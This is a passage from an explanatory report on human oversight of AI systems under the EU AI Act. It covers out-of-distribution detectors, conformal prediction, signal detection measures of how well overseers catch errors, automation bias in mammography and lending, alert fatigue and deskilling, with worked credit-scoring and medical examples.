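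The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose the credit-scoring system learned from applicants earning up to €150,000 that every extra €10,000 of income halves the odds of default. It gives someone earning €30,000 a 5% risk of default. If a clerk types €300,000 by mistake, the system halves the odds another 27 times and estimates a risk of about one in 2.5 billion. That estimate extends the pattern to an income far above any in the training data, where there is no evidence that the pattern holds.

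Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, deliberately introduced this kind of error into intensive-care records by multiplying one measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000. They then used the model's confidence to look for the corrupted records. With one type of network, this worked worse as the error grew. At a factor of 1,000, the model was more confident on a corrupted record than on an intact one about 86% of the time. The method worked much better with a transformer, a newer type of network, but the transformer still became more confident in some directions away from its training data.

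### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

A neural network that classifies things first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. If *z*ₖ is the logit for answer *k*, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest detector flags a case when the maximum softmax probability, the largest *p*ₖ, falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as a standard for comparison. It takes almost no extra computation, but it would miss the €300,000 typing error because the system's highest probability for that applicant is extremely close to 1.

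The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the logits for "repays" and "defaults" are 10 and 2 for one applicant, and 3 and −5 for another. The difference is 8 in both cases, so the softmax gives both applicants a 99.97% chance of repaying. But their energies differ, at about −10 and −3. According to *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), training pushes energy down for cases like those in the training data, so the second applicant, whose energy is higher, is more likely to be unlike those cases.

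Other detectors measure distance. Just before its final step, a network describes each case with a list of numbers, its internal representation *h*. The Mahalanobis distance compares this with the average representation μ of each class, and keeps the smallest result:

*D*²(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose two of them, roughly reflecting income and monthly spending, have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2. An applicant who is two above on income and two below on spending has a distance of about 9, although neither number is unusual on its own. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far the new case is from, say, the ten most similar training cases, rather than from the average.

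A provider can also train several models on the same task and check whether they disagree. The usual measure is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of their average prediction, minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models both put the risk of default at 50%, the result is zero because their predictions are the same. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 95%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. This separates hard cases from cases where the training data allowed different conclusions. However, models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and Li and colleagues point out that adding ordinary training data makes the models agree more, even about unfamiliar inputs.

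### Abstaining, and what conformal prediction guarantees

A system can also abstain, which means withholding its output and passing the case to a person. Conformal prediction offers a principled rule for when to abstain. It replaces the single answer with a list of plausible answers, and the system can abstain whenever the list has more than one.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that sorts skin marks into moles, harmless growths and melanomas. To set up the method, the provider takes 999 past patients whose diagnosis is known and who played no part in training. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. The provider wants the lists to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, so it takes the 900th smallest of these values, since 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. If that value is 0.7, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with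 a probability of at least 30%. If the program gives a patient 62% for mole, 35% for melanoma and 3% for harmless growth, the list contains mole and melanoma, and the patient goes to a dermatologist.

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. If no two values are the same, *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) also gives an upper limit on this probability, which is 90.1% here. The guarantee holds however bad the underlying model is, though a bad model will produce long lists.

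But the 90% is an average over all patients, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) stresses that it does not apply to each class separately. If 5% of patients have a melanoma, the program could leave melanoma off the list for all of them and still meet its target. The method also does not recognise unfamiliar inputs. If someone photographs a tattoo and the program assigns a 97% probability to melanoma, the list will contain only that diagnosis.

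The guarantee also depends on exchangeability: new patients and past ones must be as interchangeable as cards from one shuffled deck. A new camera or a different mix of diseases can break this condition. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of a shift in the data on eight supply-chain tasks. Lee set up conformal prediction with a 90% target using data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, then tested it on later data. The lists contained the correct answer between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task.

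Standard drift measures, including the population stability index, detected a change in all eight tasks but barely helped predict which would fail. The model's dependence on a single input was a better clue. In five tasks, one input accounted for more than 40% of total input importance, and in three of those five, coverage fell by over 70 percentage points. In the three tasks without such a dominant input, coverage fell by 8 to 11 points. A provider can check this dependence before selling a system, although the pattern was much weaker for random forests and simple neural networks than for the model type Lee mainly studied.

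When the change is limited, the method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovers some of the lost coverage but makes the lists longer. For arbitrary changes, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that only a weaker guarantee remains, which covers the average over a long stream of cases. Methods of this kind correct themselves as outcomes arrive, so a lender that waits twelve months for outcomes would get corrections a year late.

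### Fifty unfamiliar cases among 10,000

Suppose a large bank receives 10,000 applications a day, and 50 of them are unfamiliar. Its detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar ones (the hit rate) and 5% of the ordinary ones (the false alarm rate). On an average day it raises 47.5 correct flags and 497.5 false ones, so fewer than 9% of its 545 flags are correct.

If each check takes five minutes, the bank needs about 45 hours of staff time a day. At a lender with 100 applications a day, officers would see five or six flags a day and find a truly unfamiliar case about once every two days.

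The bank can move the threshold. The table assumes that the detector's scores for ordinary and unfamiliar cases follow bell curves of the same width.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Unfamiliar cases missed per day | Flags per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.8% | 0.5 | 1,718 | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.5 | 545 | 9% |
| 83% | 1% | 8 | 141 | 29% |
| 58% | 0.1% | 21 | 39 | 74% |

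The right setting depends on how much harm a miss does. A bank might accept eight misses a day to avoid 400 wasted checks, because officers may catch some of the missed cases anyway, but a hospital might not accept the same trade-off.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random unfamiliar case gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The bank's detector has an AUROC of 99%, yet nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. This is possible because AUROC does not reflect how rare unfamiliar cases are.

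The other common measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The name is confusing because many papers treat ordinary cases as the "positives". They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary cases pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar cases that also pass. An FPR95 of 20% therefore means a hit rate of 80% with a false alarm rate of 5%. Other papers treat unfamiliar cases as the positives, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a 95% hit rate. The bank's detector scores 5% either way, but the two numbers differ for most detectors, so buyers should ask which one they are looking at.

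### Results on easy and hard cases

Detectors do very well on inputs that look nothing like the training data and much worse on inputs that resemble it. Among recent comparisons, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on photographs, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) on medical images, and *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) on tables of data. The table below adds the older intensive-care study and gives the AUROC of the best detector in each test.

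| Study | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rozumnyi and colleagues, photographs | 99.8% (plants) | 84.2% (objects easily confused with known ones) |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, medical images | 98.5–100% (unrelated medical fields) | 96.1% on average (related images); next best 80.7% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues, intensive-care records | 99.8–100% (a different database) | 52–57% (a different age group) |
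| Wu and colleagues, data tables | 86.5% (ordinary cases from known people or sellers) | 81.8% (ordinary cases from new people or sellers) |

The hard photographs come from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, but show things that belong in none of them. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet's labellers had labelled "electric ray". At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of 21 detectors, used with a strong image model, missed 65% of these photographs, compared with 1.2% of the plant photographs.

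Models that connect images with words did somewhat better, but even the best let through about 51% of unfamiliar objects. When the researchers gave such a model the names of those objects in advance, the share fell to 6%. So the model could distinguish the unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, but it needed their names to do so reliably. A real provider would not know those names in advance.

These results carry over poorly to other fields. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on medical images and found that rankings from tests on everyday photographs did not hold. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence did especially badly. In one test, a program for recognising surgical instruments was on average 79% confident when it labelled something in familiar surgery a "grasper", whether rightly or wrongly, and 94% confident when it gave that label to something from an unfamiliar operation.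 The best detector had an advantage because it was shown examples of unfamiliar images during setup. It was mainly good at detecting a different scanner or laboratory, and did much worse when only the type of cell was new.

In tabular data, a new customer can look like a new kind of case. Wu and colleagues tested a model on gesture data and found a median confidence of 98% for known gestures from familiar sources, 51% for known gestures from new sources, and 76% for a gesture it wasn't trained on. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore tend to flag known gestures from new sources before the new gesture. A lender that starts taking applications from a new broker could have the same problem. Many evaluations hide this problem by including the same people in the reference and test data. That overlap raised the AUROC of eight detectors by 5 to 16 points.

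The near-chance result for intensive care needs some caution. The models were trained on patients over 70, and the detectors had to pick out younger ones. Many younger patients may have had measurements similar to the older patients'. If so, there was little to detect and perhaps little harm in missing them.

Results for text are mixed. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false alarm rate, detectors based on the model's uncertainty missed over 92% of cases from one unfamiliar dataset and over 95% from another, which is no better than flagging 5% of cases at random. The second dataset contains the same kind of question the model was trained on, so the model may still have answered many of those cases correctly. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used large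 language models to write artificial unfamiliar examples for training. This cut errors sharply on nine pairs of datasets, in some cases to zero.

However, a detector trained on examples of unfamiliar cases can do worse on kinds it has not seen. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors to collections of unfamiliar images. One detector reached an AUROC of 94.5% on new images from a collection it had seen, but only 74.7% on a collection it had not. A simple formula that needed no unfamiliar examples reached 80.8%. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. A provider should therefore keep whole types of unfamiliar case out of the training data and test the detector on them.

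It also has to test the detector on its own model. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports an FPR95 of 36% for the SCALE detector on one image network and 99% on another.

### Objections in principle

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), which extends work from 2022, proves that in several settings no method can reliably learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, suppose that next year's unfamiliar applicants will be either foreign students or retired people with large estates. The provider's training data contain neither group, so they look the same in both cases, but the best detector for one group may be poor for the other. Collecting more data on familiar kinds of applicants will not show the provider which detector to build.

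Fang and colleagues add that the conditions behind some of these proofs may not hold in practice. The negative results require a fixed amount of data to be enough for every possible situation. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of these results become positive if the amount may depend on the situation. This improves the theory but gives a provider limited reassurance, because the provider doesn't know which situation it is in and so can't tell when it has enough data.

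Li and colleagues object that detectors don't directly measure whether a case comes from a different source than the training data, which is what someone looking for unfamiliar inputs needs to know. Confidence-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which known answer to give, and distance-based ones measure whether its internal representation of the case is unusual. Neither reliably shows whether the case comes from a different source. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them almost identically, and a distance-based detector using the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 54%, where chance is 50%.

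Larger models are better at flagging unfamiliar cases, but the improvement with size is slow. Even a classifier trained on both ordinary and unfamiliar images could not fully separate them using a very large model's representations. Adding an "anything else" answer worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar cases that came later.

This objection matters less to an overseer. If the detector flags an applicant similar to those in the training data because the model is unsure, it has made a mistake by the researchers' standard, but the officer still has good reason to look at the file. Detectors also work well on the easy cases, which include many of the most absurd errors.

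The larger difficulty for point (a) is that overseers want to know whether the output is wrong, which is a different question from whether the input is unfamiliar. Suppose the bank's system gets 2% of ordinary applications and 30% of unfamiliar ones wrong. Each day it makes 199 mistakes on ordinary applications and 15 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar application and nothing else would lead officers to only 7% of the mistakes. It would still be worth having, because officers would find mistakes in 15 of the 50 files it flagged, but it can't replace the audits and outcome counts on the risk manager's dashboard.

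### What a provider can truthfully promise

No provider can promise that its system will recognise every case it isn't fit to judge. It can promise what it has tested, and the instructions for use could say so like this:

> The screen shows "unusual application" when an application differs strongly from those we used to build the system. In our tests, the label appeared on 97% of business loans entered by mistake, but on only 35% of applications with foreign credit histories. It also appeared on 1% of ordinary applications, which would mean about one false alarm a day at 100 applications a day. We do not know how well it works for kinds of application we have not tested. The score may be wrong even when no label appears.

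The weak result for foreign credit histories is the most useful part, because the lender learns from it that officers should check those applications whether or not the label appears. A provider that uses conformal prediction should be equally specific and state that the list contains the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, on average, for patients like those seen at the hospitals and during the months that the past cases came from. If the program moves to another hospital, the provider or the hospital should collect new cases there and set the threshold again.

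For some unfamiliar inputs, a provider can give a much stronger guarantee with simple rules. If nobody in the training data earned over €150,000, a rule that flags every higher income will catch the €300,000 typing error every time. The provider already has the information needed for such rules and can show the officer why a case was flagged. An officer who reads "Income above the range we tested" knows to check the payslip, but can't tell what to check from a Mahalanobis distance of 9.

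## How well do people notice an AI system's errors?

Most of a system's mistakes are not labelled in this way, so the officer has to notice them unprompted while working with a score that is usually right. Psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of task, and the results depend heavily on the conditions.

### Skill and willingness to reject

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study how people detect errors. Psychologists use this theory to analyse judgements based on uncertain evidence, such as whether someone heard a faint sound. For an overseer, the "signal" is an error in the system's output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm.

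The theory separates two things that a hit rate mixes together. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Response bias is how readily they reject an output, given the same evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formulas:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

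*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a credit officer rejects 80% of the system's wrong recommendations and 10% of its correct ones. Since *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, the officer's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Someone who guessed would have a sensitivity of zero. The officer's bias, *c*, is 0.22, which is positive because the officer leans slightly towards accepting recommendations.

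The table compares this careful officer with three colleagues.

| Officer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Share of all outputs rejected, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 14% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | 35% |
| Very suspicious | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Skilled | 95% | 10% | 2.9 | 14% |

The suspicious officer and the very suspicious officer both catch more errors than the careful one. The suspicious officer is no better than the careful one at telling errors from sound recommendations, and catches more because they reject more recommendations overall, including a third of the sound ones. The very suspicious officer is much worse at telling them apart, but would rank first if the bank judged its staff by how often they overrule the system.

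Overall accuracy can mislead even more. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an officer who accepts everything decides correctly 95% of the time. The careful officer decides correctly only 89.5% of the time, because they reject more correct outputs than wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two people with equal accuracy may apply different thresholds and make different kinds of mistake.

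Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If the loan program rejects more people with foreign credit histories, an officer who compares approval rates will see an error, but one who only checks whether similar applicants got similar scores may not. Which officer is right depends on the standard the bank chooses.

### Do people improve on the system alone?

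An overseer can also do harm by overruling correct outputs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

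When the AI was better than the person, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations, but when the person was better, the pair did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations.

One set of experiments in the analysis used AI systems that were right 73% of the time on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are better at judging when to trust the AI.

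Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also covered the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. Still, the two analyses had similar findings and share almost no studies.

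Neither analysis measures error detection directly. An officer who wrongly overrides the system on ten small loans but prevents one ruinous loan lowers average accuracy, yet may reduce the risks that Article 14(2) is about. Still, the averages show that a bank can't assume its officers improve on the system just because they make the final decision.

Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examined the same problem in a 2025 paper on highly reliable decision aids. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a popular article that draws on their work, lists baggage screening and face matching among the tasks where people reduced a good system's accuracy. The article suggests that this happens because people want to contribute, underestimate the system's accuracy, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. It adds that laws requiring human oversight may strengthen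 the desire to contribute. A credit officer who has never overruled the system, for example, might reasonably worry about looking superfluous.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a signal detection model to show that when a system is very accurate, overseers improve overall accuracy by leaning towards accepting its outputs. But this tendency also lets more of the system's errors through.

### When the system gives wrong advice

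The opposite failure is automation bias, where people accept advice they should have rejected. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, because experts can later establish what a scan showed.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

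| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the figures do not show how well they would have rated the same 12 without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the system was simulated, so the study measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

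In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The readers did, however, reject some of the tool's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, describes one normal scan on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, two did, although the tool had put three prompts on the images. This may be because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round,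 which would lower both hits and false alarms.

The study shows that missing prompts can mislead experienced readers, but the 32-point drop may not carry over to everyday screening. The study was small, every reader did the AI round second, and the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than any hospital would tolerate. Correct advice can also help a great deal. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a study published a week later in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

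Evidence from lending and hiring is closer to our credit officer's situation. In an experiment by European Commission researchers, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice (EU Policy Lab, 2025), so in signal detection terms their sensitivity to the unfairness was about zero.

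That result is worrying for Article 14, which relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights. It supports leaving this task mainly to the risk manager, who can compare rejection rates between groups.

People may leave an error uncorrected even when they can see it. In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, participants were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. The grading error was the same, so the difference came from what they believed about its source.

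### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out many steps on its own, so an overseer may have to check a long record of actions as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, which lists the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their accuracy.

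*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they detected errors. Its 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect. How often they detected defects varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. A provider will therefore learn little about whether overseers are in control by asking them if they feel in control.

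*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a person working with a lead AI agent and several sub-agents on three real X-ray experiments detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors. The agents caught many of one another's mistakes, so the remaining errors did not necessarily go undetected. The figures suggest that a human overseer may contribute little to detecting errors in such a team.

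*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's mistakes by reviewing its outputs and need to supervise it while it runs. That would let them step in before an irreversible action, but it requires sustained attention, which people are bad at.

### Long watches

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for up to two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They noticed fewer of the jumps as time went on, and much of the decline came in the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

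*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a newer test in which detection drops far sooner, within three minutes. People watch a stream of images and must respond to the ones that stay on the screen longer. Most stay for 0.8 seconds, and about one in ten stays for 1.12 seconds. Few jobs are this tedious, so the result does not show that a credit officer becomes ineffective after three minutes.

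Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a hit rate may fall because people become less able to see the signal or because they become more reluctant to report it. False alarms would rise in the first case and fall in the second, but people raise so few in these tasks that researchers often can't tell which cause is responsible. The cause matters to a provider because a break might restore attention, while an overseer who has stopped expecting errors may need a reminder of the consequences of missing one.

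The problem is worst for people who monitor a system but rarely have to intervene, such as those watching a fleet of driverless vehicles. A credit officer handles one file after another and can set the pace, so the greater danger there is that almost every file turns out to be fine.

### Rare errors

In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Disease is even rarer in North American breast screening, with a prevalence of about 0.4% according to Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Even if AI took half of the healthy cases away from the radiologists, the prevalence among the remaining cases would rise only to about 0.8%.

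Signal detection theory helps explain why this happens. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the threshold that produces the best results overall. In words, an overseer should reject an output only if the evidence is at least *β* times as likely for a wrong output as for a sound one, where

*β* = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (stakes when the output is sound ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

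If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold for the careful officer, whose sensitivity is 2.1, depends on how many outputs are wrong. When half are wrong, *β* is 1 and the best threshold gives a hit rate of 86%. When 5% are wrong, *β* is 19 and the hit rate falls to 37%. When 1% are wrong, it falls to 14%. The officer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in each case, but rejecting an output is more likely to be a mistake when nearly all of them are sound.

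This is a problem for point (a) because, as a provider improves its system, an overseer sees fewer errors and is likely to miss a larger share of them. Experiments with many wrong outputs, like the two mammography studies, may therefore make real oversight look easier than it is in this respect.

There is a partial remedy, because *β* in the same formula also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 5% of outputs are wrong but a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, *β* returns to 1 and the best hit rate to 86%, although the officer also rejects 14% of sound outputs. A bank that wants its officers to work like this has to tell them so and give them time for the extra checks. If it penalises every unnecessary override, it teaches them to let errors through.

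### Too many alerts

Alerts can make a rare error easier to see, but only if people still read them. Hospitals have long used prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 such alerts in outpatient care in the United States.

An override is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers also judged a sample of the overrides. About half were appropriate, but the share varied enormously:

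| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode alerts about allergies and kidney problems about equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, which suggests that those alerts were mostly useless, but nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital could not have learned this from the override rates alone.

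The useless alerts may have led doctors to dismiss the useful ones. The study doesn't prove this, but it is plausible and a familiar concern in alarm design. The detector of unfamiliar loan applications in the previous section would encourage the same habit, since fewer than one in ten of its flags was right.

Alerts also take time. In the Taib study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. The researchers advise vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because making the same detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms.

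### Losing the skill to check

An overseer needs to be able to do the task, or at least judge how well it has been done. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode this ability, because people practise less and get less feedback on their own judgement.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find these growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

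The study compared different patients at different times instead of assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so something other than AI use may explain the decline. Doctors may rarely have to work without the AI if it is reliable, but the decline would still matter for oversight, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is also less likely to notice the ones that the AI overlooks.

The credit officer faces a slower version of this problem. Someone who assessed loans by hand for ten years can tell when a score looks odd, but their successor may never have assessed an application without first seeing the system's answer. If the bank has stopped teaching manual assessment, the successor may be unable to follow an instruction to "assess these applicants by hand".

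### Green's objection

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can adopt a dubious algorithm and reassure the public that a human checks it. The human can also be blamed when something goes wrong.

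Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that developers often build such systems because human judgement is imperfect, yet humans then have to supervise them. In the meta-analyses, people added least where the system was better than they were, which supports this concern.

Green would require an agency to produce evidence that people can actually oversee an algorithm before the agency uses it with human oversight. Without that evidence, having a human reviewer would not justify using the algorithm.

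People can sometimes catch a system's errors. In an older study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected about three quarters of the wrong diagnoses. The errors they accepted harmed some patients, 10% of whom got unnecessary drugs. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that calls for mandatory tests of human oversight mentions British child welfare experts who corrected faulty algorithmic advice. The clinicians could look at the heart trace itself, and social workers often know things about a family that an algorithm does not.

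People without such independent evidence may not improve with practice. The same opinion piece reports an experiment in which participants were told how the algorithm worked but still did not learn, over several rounds, to disregard its poor recommendations.

Green's second argument is more convincing. A law that merely requires a human reviewer could well make a bad system look acceptable. This criticism applies to point (a) if authorities accept a manual and a dashboard as enough, but much less if they expect providers to show that overseers can tell a failing system from a sound one.

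### What helps people find errors

Langer and colleagues group the factors that affect error detection by whether they concern the task, the system or the person. Providers control much of the first two, and there is some evidence that changing them helps people find errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. Both what they were told beforehand and how the screen presented the material significantly affected how many errors they found.

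Dividing the work may help more than having a person repeat all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. A lender, for example, could have the system calculate the risk while the loan officer checks the facts it relied on against the payslip.

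Limiting the answers people can choose from can also help. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people chose only among answers that a conformal predictor had listed as plausible, and the combined accuracy of person and system rose on certain tasks. Training people and showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent effects.

The order of work may matter too. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and to record every disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* similarly supports collecting the human and AI judgements separately and then combining them, so that the AI's answer can't sway the person's. This takes more work, because someone has to do the whole task each time.

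A bank could hide the system's score on a sample of loan applications, perhaps one in twenty, until the officer has recorded a decision, and then compare the two. Officers would keep practising assessing applications themselves, and the bank would learn which kinds of case they judge differently from the system. Once the repayment records arrive, the bank could also check whether the officer or the system was right about the loans it made.

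## Does explaining an opaque model help people find its failures?

A credit officer who disagrees with the system's score for an applicant will want to know why the system gave it. The provider can add an explanation, such as a list of the factors that lowered the score. For medical scans, the explanation is usually a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Researchers call these explanations post hoc because a separate method generates them, while the model itself stays opaque.

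### Two kinds of understanding

Behavioural understanding means knowing what a system does, including how accurate it is, for whom, and when it fails. Mechanistic understanding means knowing how it turns an input into an output. An officer who knows that the system underestimates the risk of new businesses has behavioural understanding, even without knowing how it processes an application.

Point (a) mainly requires overseers to understand how the system behaves. It concerns the system's capacities, limitations, operation and performance, all of which a provider can describe without examining the model's internal workings. Article 13 supports this reading. In the legal text on the European Commission's site, the provider must always state the expected accuracy and what may affect it, but has to describe features that help to explain the output only "where applicable". The legislators would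 hardly have allowed that exception if they thought nobody could oversee a system without explanations.

Still, some limitations are hard to discover from behaviour alone. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. This kind of shortcut, called a spurious correlation, can work well as long as sicker patients tend to get portable X-rays, so the model might score very well on accuracy until the hospital changed its equipment. The overseer only needs a warning about the shortcut, but someone has to find it first, and examining how the model works may be the quickest way.

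### When people can see the formula

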